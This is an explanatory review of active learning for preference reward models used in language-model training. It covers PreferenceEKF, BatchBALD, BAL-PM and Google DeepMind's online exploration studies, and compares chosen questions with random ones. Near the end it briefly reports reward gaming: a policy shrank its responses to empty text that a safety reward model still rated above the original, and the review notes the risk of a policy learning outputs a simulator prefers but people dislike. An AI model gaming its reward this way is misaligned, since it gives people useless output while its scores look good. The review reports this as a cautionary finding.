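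Developers still have to decide how strongly the prior function affects the output, and Osband and colleagues call this choice essential to good performance. Their proof that the method can match exact Bayesian inference covers only a simple linear model. Their main tests used images, where labels contain little noise. For noisier data, they suggest bootstrapping, in which each z learns from a different random part of the data. Google DeepMind has since used an epistemic neural network to choose comparisons for language models.

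### PreferenceEKF

In *Efficiently Acquiring Human Feedback with Bayesian Deep Learning*, Fang, Gor and Simpson (2024) applied Bayesian deep learning to pretrained language models so that they could learn to rank answers and summaries directly from a small number of comparisons. They asked only about the most promising candidates. Their method did better than both a Gaussian process and ordinary active learning with a standard network, but they tested it with simulated users.

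Zhou and Biyik wanted to avoid retraining the reward model after every answer. Their method, PreferenceEKF, tracks uncertainty in a small number of directions and updates it with an extended Kalman filter. Engineers have long used this algorithm to estimate things like a robot's position from noisy sensor readings. PreferenceEKF uses it to estimate the reward model, treating each answer as a noisy reading.

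The method has four steps:

1. **Warm-up.** The learner trains a reward model on 8 labelled comparisons, taking 420 small training steps. It discards the weights from the first 20 steps and keeps every second set after that, which leaves 200 snapshots.
2. **Projection.** A standard technique called singular value decomposition finds the main directions in which the weights moved. The learner can then describe a reward model with 200 numbers, z, instead of thousands of weights. The full weights are θ = Az + θ\*, where A holds the directions and θ\* is the last snapshot.
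3. **Sampling.** The learner's beliefs about z form a bell curve. It draws 100 values of z, converts each into a full reward model, and asks about the comparison with the highest information gain.
4. **Update.** The person answers, and the Kalman filter adjusts the centre and width of the bell curve. The learner then returns to step 3.

The projection makes the filter practical. The reward model has two layers of 64 units, so there are 4,096 weights between those layers alone. A bell curve over just these weights would need a table of nearly 17 million entries, compared with 40,000 for 200 directions. Random directions also work if there are enough of them, and they make the warm-up unnecessary.

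With only one direction, the update is simple. Let m and v be the current mean and variance of z, and let p be the predicted probability of the first option. Let h be the rate at which p changes with z, and let y be 1 if the person picks the first option and 0 otherwise. Then

K = hv / (h²v + noise)
new mean = m + K(y − p)
new variance = v − Khv.

A surprising answer moves the mean further than an expected one. The rate h contains the factor p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2, so the filter also learns most from questions whose two answers are about equally likely.

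The example used for the Laplace approximation also shows the effect of the noise setting. If z is the reward difference, then m = 0, v = 1, p = 0.5 and h = 0.25. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a tie. With the noise set to 0.25, the filter moves the mean to 0.40 and the standard deviation to 0.89, almost the same result as before. But Zhou and Biyik fix the noise at 0.07 for every comparison. In this example, that would move the mean to 0.94 and the standard deviation to 0.73, so the filter would give far too much weight to a single answer about a close comparison.

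A low setting suits their simulated labeller, which made mistakes in 5% to 15% of comparisons. Real labellers would probably need a higher setting. If they are right about 83% of the time, as estimated earlier for Stiennon and colleagues' labellers, the variance of their answers is about 0.14. Zhou and Biyik report that performance is sensitive to this setting. When it was too low, the reward model improved over the first few answers and then got steadily worse.

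### How well PreferenceEKF worked

The 12 simulated control tasks come from D4RL, a collection of recorded robot behaviour. The robots walked, navigated mazes or twirled a pen with a mechanical hand. After the warm-up, the learner chose its 60 questions from 150,000 pairs of short recordings, and a program answered them using the task's true reward.

Zhou and Biyik compared their method, PreferenceEKF, with dropout, an ensemble of five networks, the Laplace approximation, and Markov chain Monte Carlo applied only to the network's last layer. They scored each reward model by its log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the preferred option in 3,000 test comparisons. PreferenceEKF's average score over the whole run was significantly higher than those of dropout, the ensemble and Laplace. Its lead over last-layer sampling was small enough to be due to chance.

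The table shows how much each method gained from choosing questions by information gain instead of at random.

| Method | Gain in score over random questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Most of PreferenceEKF's lead therefore came from something other than its choice of questions. It was often ahead before it had selected any. Zhou and Biyik suggest that it overfitted the eight warm-up comparisons less than the other methods did. PreferenceEKF also used more sampled models, but this does not explain its lead, since it still came first when every method used five.

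PreferenceEKF was also much faster, mostly because it processes only the newest answer, while the other methods go back over all of them. A run took about 12 minutes, compared with almost 6 hours for Laplace and 13 hours for last-layer sampling. The ensemble took roughly five times as long as PreferenceEKF. When Zhou and Biyik cut the other methods' training to match, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace failed to learn.

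The researchers then tried three V-D4RL tasks, where the learner sees images instead of exact positions and speeds. They started with a pretrained image network, trained it further on 150 labelled comparisons, and applied the filter only to the layers that predict reward. PreferenceEKF did about as well as an ensemble and better than dropout. Choosing which questions to ask helped on average, but the effect varied between tasks. They used no human answers here either.

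In the one test with human answers, which used comparisons collected from many people online, none of the five methods predicted preferences well, and none did better by choosing its questions. Zhou and Biyik think that the people wanted different things, which a bell curve with one peak cannot capture. A posterior with several peaks might not be enough either, because each sampled reward model still describes a single set of preferences, so lasting disagreement between people looks like noise in the answers. Zhou and Biyik designed the method for one annotator and leave groups to future work.

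Better reward models did not lead to better behaviour in the D4RL tasks. Policies trained on the reward models from all the methods were of similar quality, close to those trained on the true reward. Zhou and Biyik also say it is unclear whether their method will work for reward models as large as today's language models.

### How to test an uncertainty estimate

Calibration is a common test of a model's uncertainty. Predictions are well calibrated if, when the model gives an option a 70% chance, people pick it 70% of the time. Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the answer. On a walking task, PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods and the second-lowest Brier score, behind the ensemble.

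Zhou and Biyik take this as evidence of a good approximation to the posterior. But these scores depend only on the average prediction, which is the same for pairs A and B, so they don't measure the disagreement among the averaged predictions that active learning relies on.

A model can also be well calibrated and still be wrong about most comparisons. Suppose it gives the favoured option a probability of 0.7 in each of 300 comparisons, and the true probability is 0.7 in the first hundred, 0.9 in the second and 0.5 in the third. People pick the favoured option 70% of the time overall, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But its prediction is right only for the first hundred, so the learner should ask about the other two hundred.

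Active learning needs an uncertainty estimate that is higher where the model's error is larger. Researchers can test this by ranking the comparisons twice, once by how much the models disagree and once by the actual error, and then correlating the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the orders match exactly, and 0 means that disagreement doesn't help predict where the errors are.

Measuring the error requires the true probability, but a person's answer shows only which option they picked. If the true probability is 0.5, even a perfect model will seem wrong half the time. Researchers therefore use a simulated labeller whose probabilities they know. When Gleave and Irving did this for language reward models, they found good calibration but only a weak correlation between disagreement and error.

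Osband and colleagues prove that a learner can predict individual answers almost as well as possible and still make decisions no better than random guesses. But accurate joint predictions are enough for near-optimal decisions. Researchers can score joint predictions against ordinary answers without knowing the true probabilities.

Errors that all the sampled models share do the most harm to active learning. If every model predicts 0.7 for a comparison where the true probability is 0.9, the estimated information gain is zero, so the learner will skip that comparison as long as the models' predictions differ on any other.

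## Why did early trials with language models save no labels, and what changed?

Active learning had worked fairly well on simulated robots and computer games before anyone tried it on language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips and asked which was better. With 700 answers for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, their system learned most of the tasks without access to the true score.

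The system chose its questions with an ensemble of three reward models. It drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and had each model predict which clip a person would prefer. It then asked about the pairs on which the predictions had the highest variance.

To measure what this rule contributed, the researchers replaced it with random selection and left the rest of the system unchanged. A program answered the questions according to the true score. The researchers published learning curves but did not count how many tasks the rule helped or hurt, though they acknowledge that it made performance worse in some. Gleave and Irving later summarised the experiment as an improvement in about three quarters of the tasks. Each curve averages only three to five runs, so some differences in either direction may be due to chance.

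The timing of the questions had a clearer effect. When they all came at the beginning, the reward model learned only part of the goal, because it was never trained on the behaviour that the policy developed later. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the rallies were very long.

Christiano and colleagues also found that the system learned significantly more from each question about longer clips than from each question about shorter ones. *LEMUR* (2026), a study of simulated robots whose teachers have conflicting preferences, reports that picking the most uncertain pairs from ten times as many candidates did modestly better than random selection, but that the amount of behaviour each question covered made much more difference.

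Results also vary with the task and the way the learner estimates uncertainty. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) compared random questions with questions chosen by ensembles and by dropout. In a simple maze, 15 answers to questions chosen by an ensemble were enough to train a policy almost as good as one trained on the true reward. The table gives the policies' scores on three other tasks.

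| Task | Random | Ensemble disagreement | Dropout disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 84.4 |
| Hopping robot | 81.9 | 86.7 | 72.0 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 86.2 |

The researchers conclude that ensembles do at least as well as random selection, but the traffic task is an exception. Dropout did worse than random selection on all three tasks.

None of these savings were worth much money. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per question, so 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing time to train the player cost $25. Comparing summaries is much slower. At five minutes each, 5,000 comparisons would take more than 400 hours, so reducing the number of labels would save far more with language models.

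### The first trial

Gleave and Irving tested whether the method would also work with language models. They used TL;DR, a dataset of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They hid the labels on its 92,858 training comparisons and let the learner reveal 4,096 of them. At each step, the learner drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of one it chose. Its reward models started from a language model with 417 million parameters, which is very small by today's standards.

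They compared four acquisition rules:

- Random selection ignored the model's predictions.
- Uncertainty sampling chose the comparison whose predicted probability was closest to 0.5.
- Thompson sampling picked one member of the ensemble at random and chose the comparison for which that member predicted the highest reward.
- The variance rule chose the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most, as Christiano and colleagues had done.

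None of the other three rules significantly outperformed random selection. This was true after both 1,024 and 4,096 labels, and for summaries of both news articles and Reddit posts.

But the experiment could have missed a modest saving. Even with all 92,858 labels, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with people on only 61.8% of the Reddit test comparisons, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points over five runs. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, doubling the number of labels raised accuracy by about 1.1 points. At that rate, a rule that saved a third of the labels would raise accuracy by only about 0.6 points when given the same number of labels, a difference that five runs could easily fail to detect.

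Gleave and Irving blame the failure of uncertainty sampling on answer noise, which varies greatly between comparisons of summaries and is often large enough to mask the epistemic uncertainty. The variance rule measures disagreement between models, so it should have avoided this problem. It still failed, possibly because the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were poor, the rule used them badly, or all the comparisons were about equally informative.

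To check the estimates, the researchers trained a reward model on the full dataset and used it as a simulated labeller, or oracle. They trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels sampled from the oracle's probabilities. They could then compare how much each ensemble's members disagreed about a comparison with the ensemble's error, measured as the gap between its predicted probabilities and the oracle's.

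The rank correlation between the models' disagreement and their error was about 0.25 for an ensemble of three models and 0.36 for an ensemble of 42, the best result in the experiment. Disagreement therefore explained at most 13% of the variation in error. Gleave and Irving conclude that the trial saved no labels largely because the uncertainty estimates were poor.

But a correlation of 0.36 is still useful. If disagreement and error both followed bell curves, the comparison with the most disagreement out of 16 would have an error about 0.6 standard deviations above the average. If disagreement predicted error perfectly, that figure would be 1.8. The learner should have found somewhat larger errors than random selection did. Either the benefit was too small to detect, or the comparisons with the largest errors were not the ones that taught the model most. Gleave and Irving could not rule out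 that the comparisons were all similarly informative. They suggest measuring the best possible result by repeatedly choosing the labels that most improve accuracy on other data.

### Were the reward models too alike?

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble gave poor estimates because its members all started from the same pretrained language model. Most earlier ensembles that worked well were made of networks trained from scratch, which can end up quite different from one another. Fine-tuning changes a pretrained model only slightly, so the members may score summaries in much the same way and make the same mistakes.

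If this is right, pretraining and active learning, both meant to save labels, work against each other. A pretrained model needs few labels because it already knows a lot about language, and it keeps that knowledge only if fine-tuning changes the model little. But the less fine-tuning changes the model, the more alike the ensemble's members remain. Gleave and Irving propose pretraining several smaller language models separately, or building uncertainty into pretraining.

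The researchers didn't test the explanation by comparing their ensemble with one built from separately pretrained models. Bootstrapping made no significant difference to the estimates. Larger ensembles did better, and they speculate that thousands of members might be enough, perhaps with a smaller network generating the weights. This suggests that part of the problem was having too few members, but adding members that shared the same mistakes would not remove those mistakes.

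Melo and colleagues accept that the uncertainty estimates were poor but add another explanation. Methods such as BALD assume that the learner retrains after every answer. Retraining a language model that often would be far too slow and would leave most labellers waiting, so developers collect labels in batches. A batch may contain many nearly identical questions.

### Questions that repeat each other

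Suppose a learner has four equally likely reward models. Two of them favour long summaries and two favour short ones. Within each of these groups, one model prefers a formal tone and the other a casual one. The learner can choose two of these three questions:

| Question | Four predictions | Gain on its own (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Length: long or short summary of a post | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.71 |
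| Length again: almost the same two summaries | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.71 |
| Tone: formal or casual summary | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.53 |

A learner that picks the two highest-scoring questions ends up with two about length. Their scores add up to 1.43 bits, but the two answers together provide only 0.88 bits. The first answer already shows fairly clearly which length the person prefers, so the second adds only 0.17 bits. One question about length and one about tone together provide 1.24 bits, even though the tone question has the lowest score.

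Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, solve this by scoring the whole batch together. They apply the formula for information gain to all the answers at once:

joint gain = H(y₁, …, y_b) − (E[H(y₁ | θ)] + … + E[H(y_b | θ)]).

Here b is the number of questions in the batch. The first term is the entropy of all the answers together. It is lower if the learner predicts that some answers will match, so near-copies of a question add little to it. The remaining terms subtract the answer noise for each question separately, because the noise in different answers is independent once the right reward model is known.

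Checking every possible batch would take too long, so BatchBALD builds one step by step. It starts with the question with the highest gain, then repeatedly adds the one that raises the joint gain most. In the example, it would start with a length question and then choose tone, which adds 0.53 bits instead of 0.17. The joint gain has diminishing returns, meaning that a question never adds more to a batch than it would have added to part of that batch. Step-by-step selection therefore provably reaches at least 63% of the highest possible joint gain.

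Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal tested BatchBALD on a set of handwritten digits in which each image appeared three times with slight random changes. With batches of 10, BALD did worse than random selection, while BatchBALD still worked well. On the standard digits, without deliberate copies, the network typically needed 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy with BatchBALD and 250 with BALD. On a harder set that included letters, BALD did no better than random selection, and BatchBALD beat both.

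BatchBALD needs the entropy of the full set of answers, which is hard to compute for large batches because the number of possible combinations doubles with each added comparison. Ten comparisons have 1,024 combinations, and 320 have about 10⁹⁶. For larger batches, BatchBALD estimates the entropy from a sample of combinations, but this still takes a lot of computation and adds error. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, note that it rarely works for batches of more than 5 to 10. In their test, BatchBALD took more than nine minutes to choose 10 images from a pool of 10,000, and more than eight hours to choose 500.

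Researchers have looked for ways to score a batch with less computation. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) approximates BatchBALD for large batches. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), a paper on reward models for language models, notes that the Bradley-Terry model becomes logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model, if the reward is a weighted sum of features. It also cites a method that scores a set of questions by the determinant of the set's feature matrix, a number that is low when the questions are similar.

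### Adding chance to the choice

Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues took a much simpler approach. Each new label changes the model, which changes the score of every remaining question. They confirmed that the current ranking becomes a worse guide to later rankings as labels accumulate, especially for the questions with the highest scores. Choosing the top-scoring questions therefore means relying on the ranking as if it were exact, even though it will soon be out of date.

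They propose drawing the batch at random, with higher-scoring questions more likely to appear. In one version, PowerBALD, the probability of drawing a question is proportional to

(information gain)^β.

If β is 0, the draw is random. As β grows, the draw comes closer to picking the questions with the top scores. Of the other two variants, SoftmaxBALD uses an exponential function of the score, and SoftRankBALD uses the question's position in the ranking.

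In the earlier example, a learner using PowerBALD with β at 1 would ask about length twice in about 42% of draws, whereas one taking the top scores always would. PowerBALD avoids repetition only by spreading its choices more widely, without detecting that the two questions are alike. Yet on digits with four copies of each image, it came close to BatchBALD, and with careful tuning of β the random draws did better. Choosing 500 images took 0.2 seconds, the same as taking the top scores.

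The benefit on real text may be small. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) compared batch methods on five classification tasks made from Yelp reviews. PowerBALD scored 1.3 to 2.2 points higher than random selection on four of them and 0.2 points lower on the fifth. A version of EPIG, the rule based on information about predictions, that drew questions according to their ranking beat random selection by 2 to 4 points on all five. CoreSet, which selects for variety alone and ignores the model's uncertainty, scored 10 to 18 points lower than random selection.

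### How BAL-PM chooses a batch

Melo and colleagues combine information gain with a separate measure of variety. They call their method the Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling, or BAL-PM. It starts from a pretrained language model whose weights never change, and it works as follows:

1. **Features.** The language model reads every post and summary in the pool once and turns each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts have similar lists. The learner saves these lists and doesn't run the language model again.
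2. **Ensemble.** The learner trains several adapters, small networks that take these lists as input and predict which summary people prefer. Their disagreement gives the information gain for each comparison.
3. **Variety.** For each post, the learner counts how many of its close neighbours it has already chosen. Posts with few chosen neighbours get a bonus, and so do unusual posts that lie far from the others.
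4. **Selection.** The learner picks the comparison with the highest total of information gain and bonus, updates the counts, and repeats until it has 320 comparisons.
5. **Labels.** People answer the 320 questions. The learner retrains the adapters from scratch and starts the next batch.

With the settings that Melo and colleagues used, the total score is

information gain + 0.01 × (ln D − ψ(n + 1)).

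D is twice the distance from the post to its 13th nearest neighbour among all posts, chosen or not, so it is large for an unusual post. The count n is the number of chosen posts within D/2 of the post. The digamma function, ψ, behaves much like a logarithm, rising by 1 when the learner chooses a post's first neighbour, by ½ for the second and by ⅓ for the third.

Suppose two comparisons come from equally unusual posts. The first has an information gain of 0.035, and the learner has already chosen one neighbour of its post. The second has a gain of 0.030 and no chosen neighbours. The neighbour lowers the first comparison's score by 0.01, so the learner picks the second. If it had already chosen one neighbour of each post, it would pick the first.

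The bonus comes from a standard way of estimating entropy, which here means how widely the chosen posts are spread, not uncertainty about answers. It uses the whole pool of posts because, at the beginning, too few have been chosen to show which kinds are common. This reduced the number of Reddit labels needed by about 20% compared with a simpler version that measures distances only between chosen posts.

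Only the counts change within a batch. The information gain of each comparison stays the same until people answer, so BAL-PM, unlike BatchBALD, doesn't calculate how one answer would affect the value of another. It assumes that questions about similar posts will provide similar information. This takes little compute, but it could miss some repetition. Questions about two very different posts may test the same preference for long summaries, and BAL-PM would treat them as varied.

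### What BAL-PM saved

Melo and colleagues used the same Reddit comparisons as Gleave and Irving, but with a language model of 7 billion parameters and up to 24,000 labels. They scored the reward models by log-likelihood, which shows smaller improvements than accuracy does because it depends on the predicted probabilities. On the Reddit data, their method, BAL-PM, needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same score.

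BAL-PM needed 68% fewer labels to reach the same score on the news articles, known as the CNN/DM dataset. But every label still came from the Reddit pool, so the result shows that a varied set of Reddit questions prepares a reward model better for unfamiliar text, not how many labels BAL-PM would save if people were labelling news summaries.

With only 24,000 labels, BAL-PM also matched a reward model trained on all 92,858. Most of that difference is probably because the later labels add little. If the one-third saving also held at this point, random selection would have needed about 36,000 labels to match the same model.

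Ordinary BALD, with the same ensemble, did no better than random selection on Reddit, but it helped on news. The pool holds several comparisons for each of about 14,000 posts, and BALD often picked many from the same post, sometimes more than ten in one batch. Only about 70% of the posts in its batches were distinct. BAL-PM's batches contained no repeated posts for almost the whole run. It also did better than PowerBALD and the other random draws on both datasets.

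The savings did not depend on the size of the language model. With models of 70 billion and 140 billion parameters, BAL-PM needed 31% to 33% fewer Reddit labels than random selection, while BALD still saved none. Each experiment took about a day on one graphics processor, plus about four days to compute the features for the larger models.

Melo and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method:

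- Without the variety bonus, BAL-PM becomes BALD and loses its advantage on Reddit.
- Without information gain, it chooses varied posts but performs worse than the full method.
- When the researchers replaced information gain with total uncertainty, which includes answer noise, it did much worse. They attribute this to how often labellers disagree.
- Adding the variety bonus to two other ways of estimating uncertainty, one of them dropout, improved both.

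These results count against the strongest version of Gleave and Irving's explanation, that similarity between an ensemble's members makes its uncertainty estimates useless. BAL-PM's adapters all use one frozen language model, so they share even more than fully fine-tuned copies do, yet their disagreement still helped the learner choose what to label. Similarity may still weaken the estimates.

Repetition doesn't fully explain the earlier failure either. Melo and colleagues describe Gleave and Irving's rule as BALD, but it used variance and chose each comparison from a fresh random set of 16. The pool held about 14,000 posts, so a set would rarely include two comparisons from the same post, and the learner could hardly have filled a batch with copies as BALD did. A small model, noisy accuracy scores and weak uncertainty estimates probably mattered more. The main evidence that variety helps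 is Melo and colleagues' own comparison of BALD and BAL-PM, which used the same ensemble and pool for both.

### What the savings leave open

BAL-PM uses the language model to measure how similar posts are. If the pool contains meaningless text, and the model scatters it instead of grouping it together, each piece will look new and BAL-PM could waste labels on it. Melo and colleagues compare this to the "noisy TV" problem, in which a system rewarded for finding new things gets stuck watching random static. They expect better language models to reduce the risk. The Reddit dataset hardly tests this risk because its posts are mostly coherent.

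The savings also leave out a separate set of 33,083 labelled comparisons, more than the 24,000 that the learner acquired. The researchers checked results on this set to choose the strength of the bonus and other settings, and to decide when to stop training. A developer starting a new task would not have these labels. The settings may carry over, since the same bonus strength worked for all three language models, and values ten times higher or lower still performed well. But all these experiments used labels from a single collection of Reddit comparisons.

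Melo and colleagues did not train a language model with the resulting reward models. They argue that better predictions of preferences should lead to better behaviour, and cite earlier work in support. They tested this themselves on a toy problem in which prompts and responses were numbers between 0 and 1, and found that reward models with a higher log-likelihood did pick better responses. But Zhou and Biyik found no such link in their robot tasks.

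Later work has moved a little closer to actual use. Zhao and Jun report that their rule, which favours uncertain near-ties, also improved best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests active selection while a language model is being trained, giving each method the same number of labels. It suggests that random selection may compete so well with active selection because the responses modern models write may already form a rich and relevant set of questions, which leaves less for an acquisition rule to improve.

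## When does choosing questions beat random selection in training today's language models?

BAL-PM chose its questions from a fixed pool, which suits offline training. According to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), most developers who train language models on human preferences still work offline. They collect comparisons once, on responses from a model that doesn't change, and train the reward model on those comparisons.

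In online training, the language model (the policy) generates new responses, someone compares two of them, and the developers update both the reward model and the policy before asking the next questions. Even a random pair therefore resembles the responses that the reward model will have to score next, whereas a fixed pool may be full of responses that the policy no longer generates.

Improving on random selection is harder here because random selection is already fairly well targeted. An acquisition rule also has to score new responses after every update, so it can't prepare everything in advance as BAL-PM did. But the questions can be about any response the model can write.

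### Google DeepMind's first study

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, chose questions from newly written responses but kept the language model fixed. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 responses, and an acquisition rule picked two. A simulator then answered in place of a person. The simulator was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on Anthropic's preference data, and its answers were drawn from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. After every 32 answers, the researchers updated the separate reward model that was learning from them.

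To measure progress, they let Gemini Nano write 100 responses to a new prompt and used the learned reward model to pick the best. The simulator compared this response with an ordinary one from the same model. They tested four rules:

- Passive exploration took two responses at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favoured responses with a high predicted reward, using a single reward model.
- Infomax took the pair for which the predicted choice varied most between sampled reward models.
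- Double Thompson sampling drew two reward models and took the favourite response of each.

Double Thompson sampling needed far fewer answers than passive exploration to reach a high win rate. It also beat Boltzmann exploration, the best rule the researchers found that ignores uncertainty, so the uncertainty estimates were useful.

Infomax used the same estimates and did worse. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it can waste questions on responses already known to be poor. Lindner and colleagues' method avoids this problem by counting only information that helps to choose a policy. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) expresses the same idea mathematically, scoring a set of comparisons by how precisely they determine the parts of the model that affect the final policy.

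### Learning while the model changes

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, then let the language model learn as well. They started with a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma that had not yet learned from preferences. They used each of 200,000 training prompts once, in batches of 64, on subjects such as writing, coding, maths and science. A new simulator, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, supplied the answers.

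Their reward model is an epistemic neural network with an ensemble of 100 members. The members share one large network and differ only in small additions on top of it, which together add less than 5% to the parameter count.

The policy writes sixteen responses to each prompt, which can form 120 pairs. The learner asks about the pair on which the ensemble's predictions have the highest variance, the infomax rule from the earlier study. There may have been less reason to avoid that rule this time, because a policy that keeps improving writes fewer bad responses to waste questions on.

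In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which give the same answer. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", which give different answers, so the model would learn more from a comparison of those two.

However, this example comes from the reward model's starting weights, before the ensemble had learned anything from the simulator. The members' disagreement then reflected how differently the network represented the two responses, not uncertainty about preferences. Early in training, the rule may therefore work mainly by avoiding pairs of responses with the same meaning. A simpler rule that picked dissimilar responses might give some of the same benefit.

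### What produced the tenfold saving

With fewer than 20,000 answers, this method matched an offline version trained on 200,000. At five minutes per answer, the difference would be about 15,000 hours of work. But the two versions differ in several ways, as the table shows.

| Version | Model that writes the responses | Positive term in the update | Pair shown to the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | No | Random |
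| Periodic | Policy renewed every 25,600 answers | No | Random |
| Online | Latest policy | Yes | Random pair out of sixteen responses |
| Online with chosen questions | Latest policy | Yes | Pair with the highest variance |

The positive term, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge, solves a problem with online training. Earlier methods often improved for a while and then got sharply worse. During training, the policy becomes more or less likely to write a response according to

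signal = p − ½ + ε.

Here p is the reward model's probability that the response beats the one it is paired with, and ε is the nudge, a small positive number. If p is 0.7, the two responses get signals of 0.2 and −0.2 without a nudge. With ε at 0.05, they get 0.25 and −0.15. The nudge slightly favours everything the policy currently writes. This probably steadies the policy, because making a response less likely must make other text more likely, and that text may be worse.

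The researchers also tried stopping before the decline and lowering the learning rate, but both gave worse results than the nudge. Without the nudge, online training would have looked much less attractive, whichever questions it used.

The tenfold figure compares the last row of the table with the first, so it combines the effects of online training, the nudge and the choice of questions. The fair test of question choice compares the last two rows, because both versions write sixteen responses per prompt and use the nudge. The reward model with the ensemble also has a larger final part, but the researchers found that enlarging this part did not help the other versions.

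The version with chosen questions did better, and Asghari and colleagues say online learning and question choice each brought enormous gains. But they show the difference between the last two rows only as a gap between curves, and give a number only for the comparison with offline training. A developer who already trains online should not expect a tenfold saving from adding an acquisition rule.

The simulator is another reason for caution. The researchers deliberately made it much larger than the learner's reward model so that its preferences would be hard to predict, as people's are. But it follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as the learner assumes, and it makes none of the mistakes people make when they are tired or misread a question. The simulator also judged the final responses, so the policy's win rate would have risen if it had learned to produce responses that the simulator prefers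 but people dislike.

Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold saving, in which a million answers to chosen questions do as much as a billion answers in offline training. To get this figure, they fitted a curve to each method's results and extended it:

win rate = 1 − ½ × (n/a)^(−b).

Here n is the number of answers, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many answers as the 200,000 training prompts could supply. It also depends heavily on b, which controls how quickly the win rate improves. For the saving to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 answers to 1,000-fold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large with chosen questions as in offline training. If the true ratio were 1.5, the saving at a million answers would be about 70-fold.

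### A trial that random selection won

*Random Is Hard to Beat* compares random and active selection within online training, which the tenfold figure does not. The researchers used direct preference optimisation to train four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, usually three times per setting. Other models, called judges, provided the labels and scored the results. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5.

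The table shows how often judges from the GPT-5 family preferred the trained model's responses to those of the same model before training.

| Task | Model in training | Judge | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
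| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

Random selection did better in all six rows. On general instructions, active selection left the model about as good as it was before training. With weaker judges, the results were mixed. On harmlessness, active selection had the higher average in six of nine comparisons, but many of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

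The acquisition rule is probably part of the reason. It first picks the prompts for which the model's responses have the highest entropy, meaning they vary the most. Among those, it picks the pairs of responses with the largest predicted difference in reward. Neither step measures epistemic uncertainty. A model can write many different poems for the same request even if the learner can predict exactly which poems the person likes.

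A large predicted difference means the model is already confident about which response is better. By the earlier approximation for information gain, a question with a reward difference of 3 provides less than a fifth as much information as a tie if the models disagree equally about both. The rule can still help early on, when confident predictions are often wrong and a correction teaches the model a lot. Later, most of the confident predictions are right, so the answers only confirm them. *ActiveDPO*, another study, tested a version of this rule and gave this explanation for why it did worse than random selection on one of the study's models.

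### When training collapsed

Active selection did have one advantage in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. The researchers gave the trained models seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning to check that they had not lost other abilities. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with Beaver, a reward model designed for safety, its accuracy on these tests fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points with random selection and stayed the same with active selection. With the weakest judge, the loss was 12.4 points with random selection and 0.4 with active selection.

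The runs behind these averages varied widely. The standard deviation for random selection with Beaver was 15.9 points, about what three runs would give if one lost nearly 30 points and the other two hardly changed. Active selection seems to have prevented occasional large losses without improving ordinary runs.

Active selection did not prevent losses everywhere. Llama-3.2-3B, trained on general instructions with the weakest judge, lost 9.4 points on average with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection. With Skywork, a stronger reward model, two of the three models lost more than 9 points under both methods. The Gemma-2B result is therefore a weak reason to use active selection as a safeguard.

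The collapses also show that a judge's approval doesn't guarantee useful responses. In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero. By step 500, all sixteen sampled responses were empty, which made them harmless but useless, yet Beaver rated them above the original model's responses more than 70% of the time.

### How far the two results conflict

The Google DeepMind result and *Random Is Hard to Beat* are more compatible than they seem because they use different baselines. The tenfold saving is relative to offline training, whereas the negative result is relative to random questions in online training. Online training could account for most of the saving, and a particular acquisition rule could still add nothing further.

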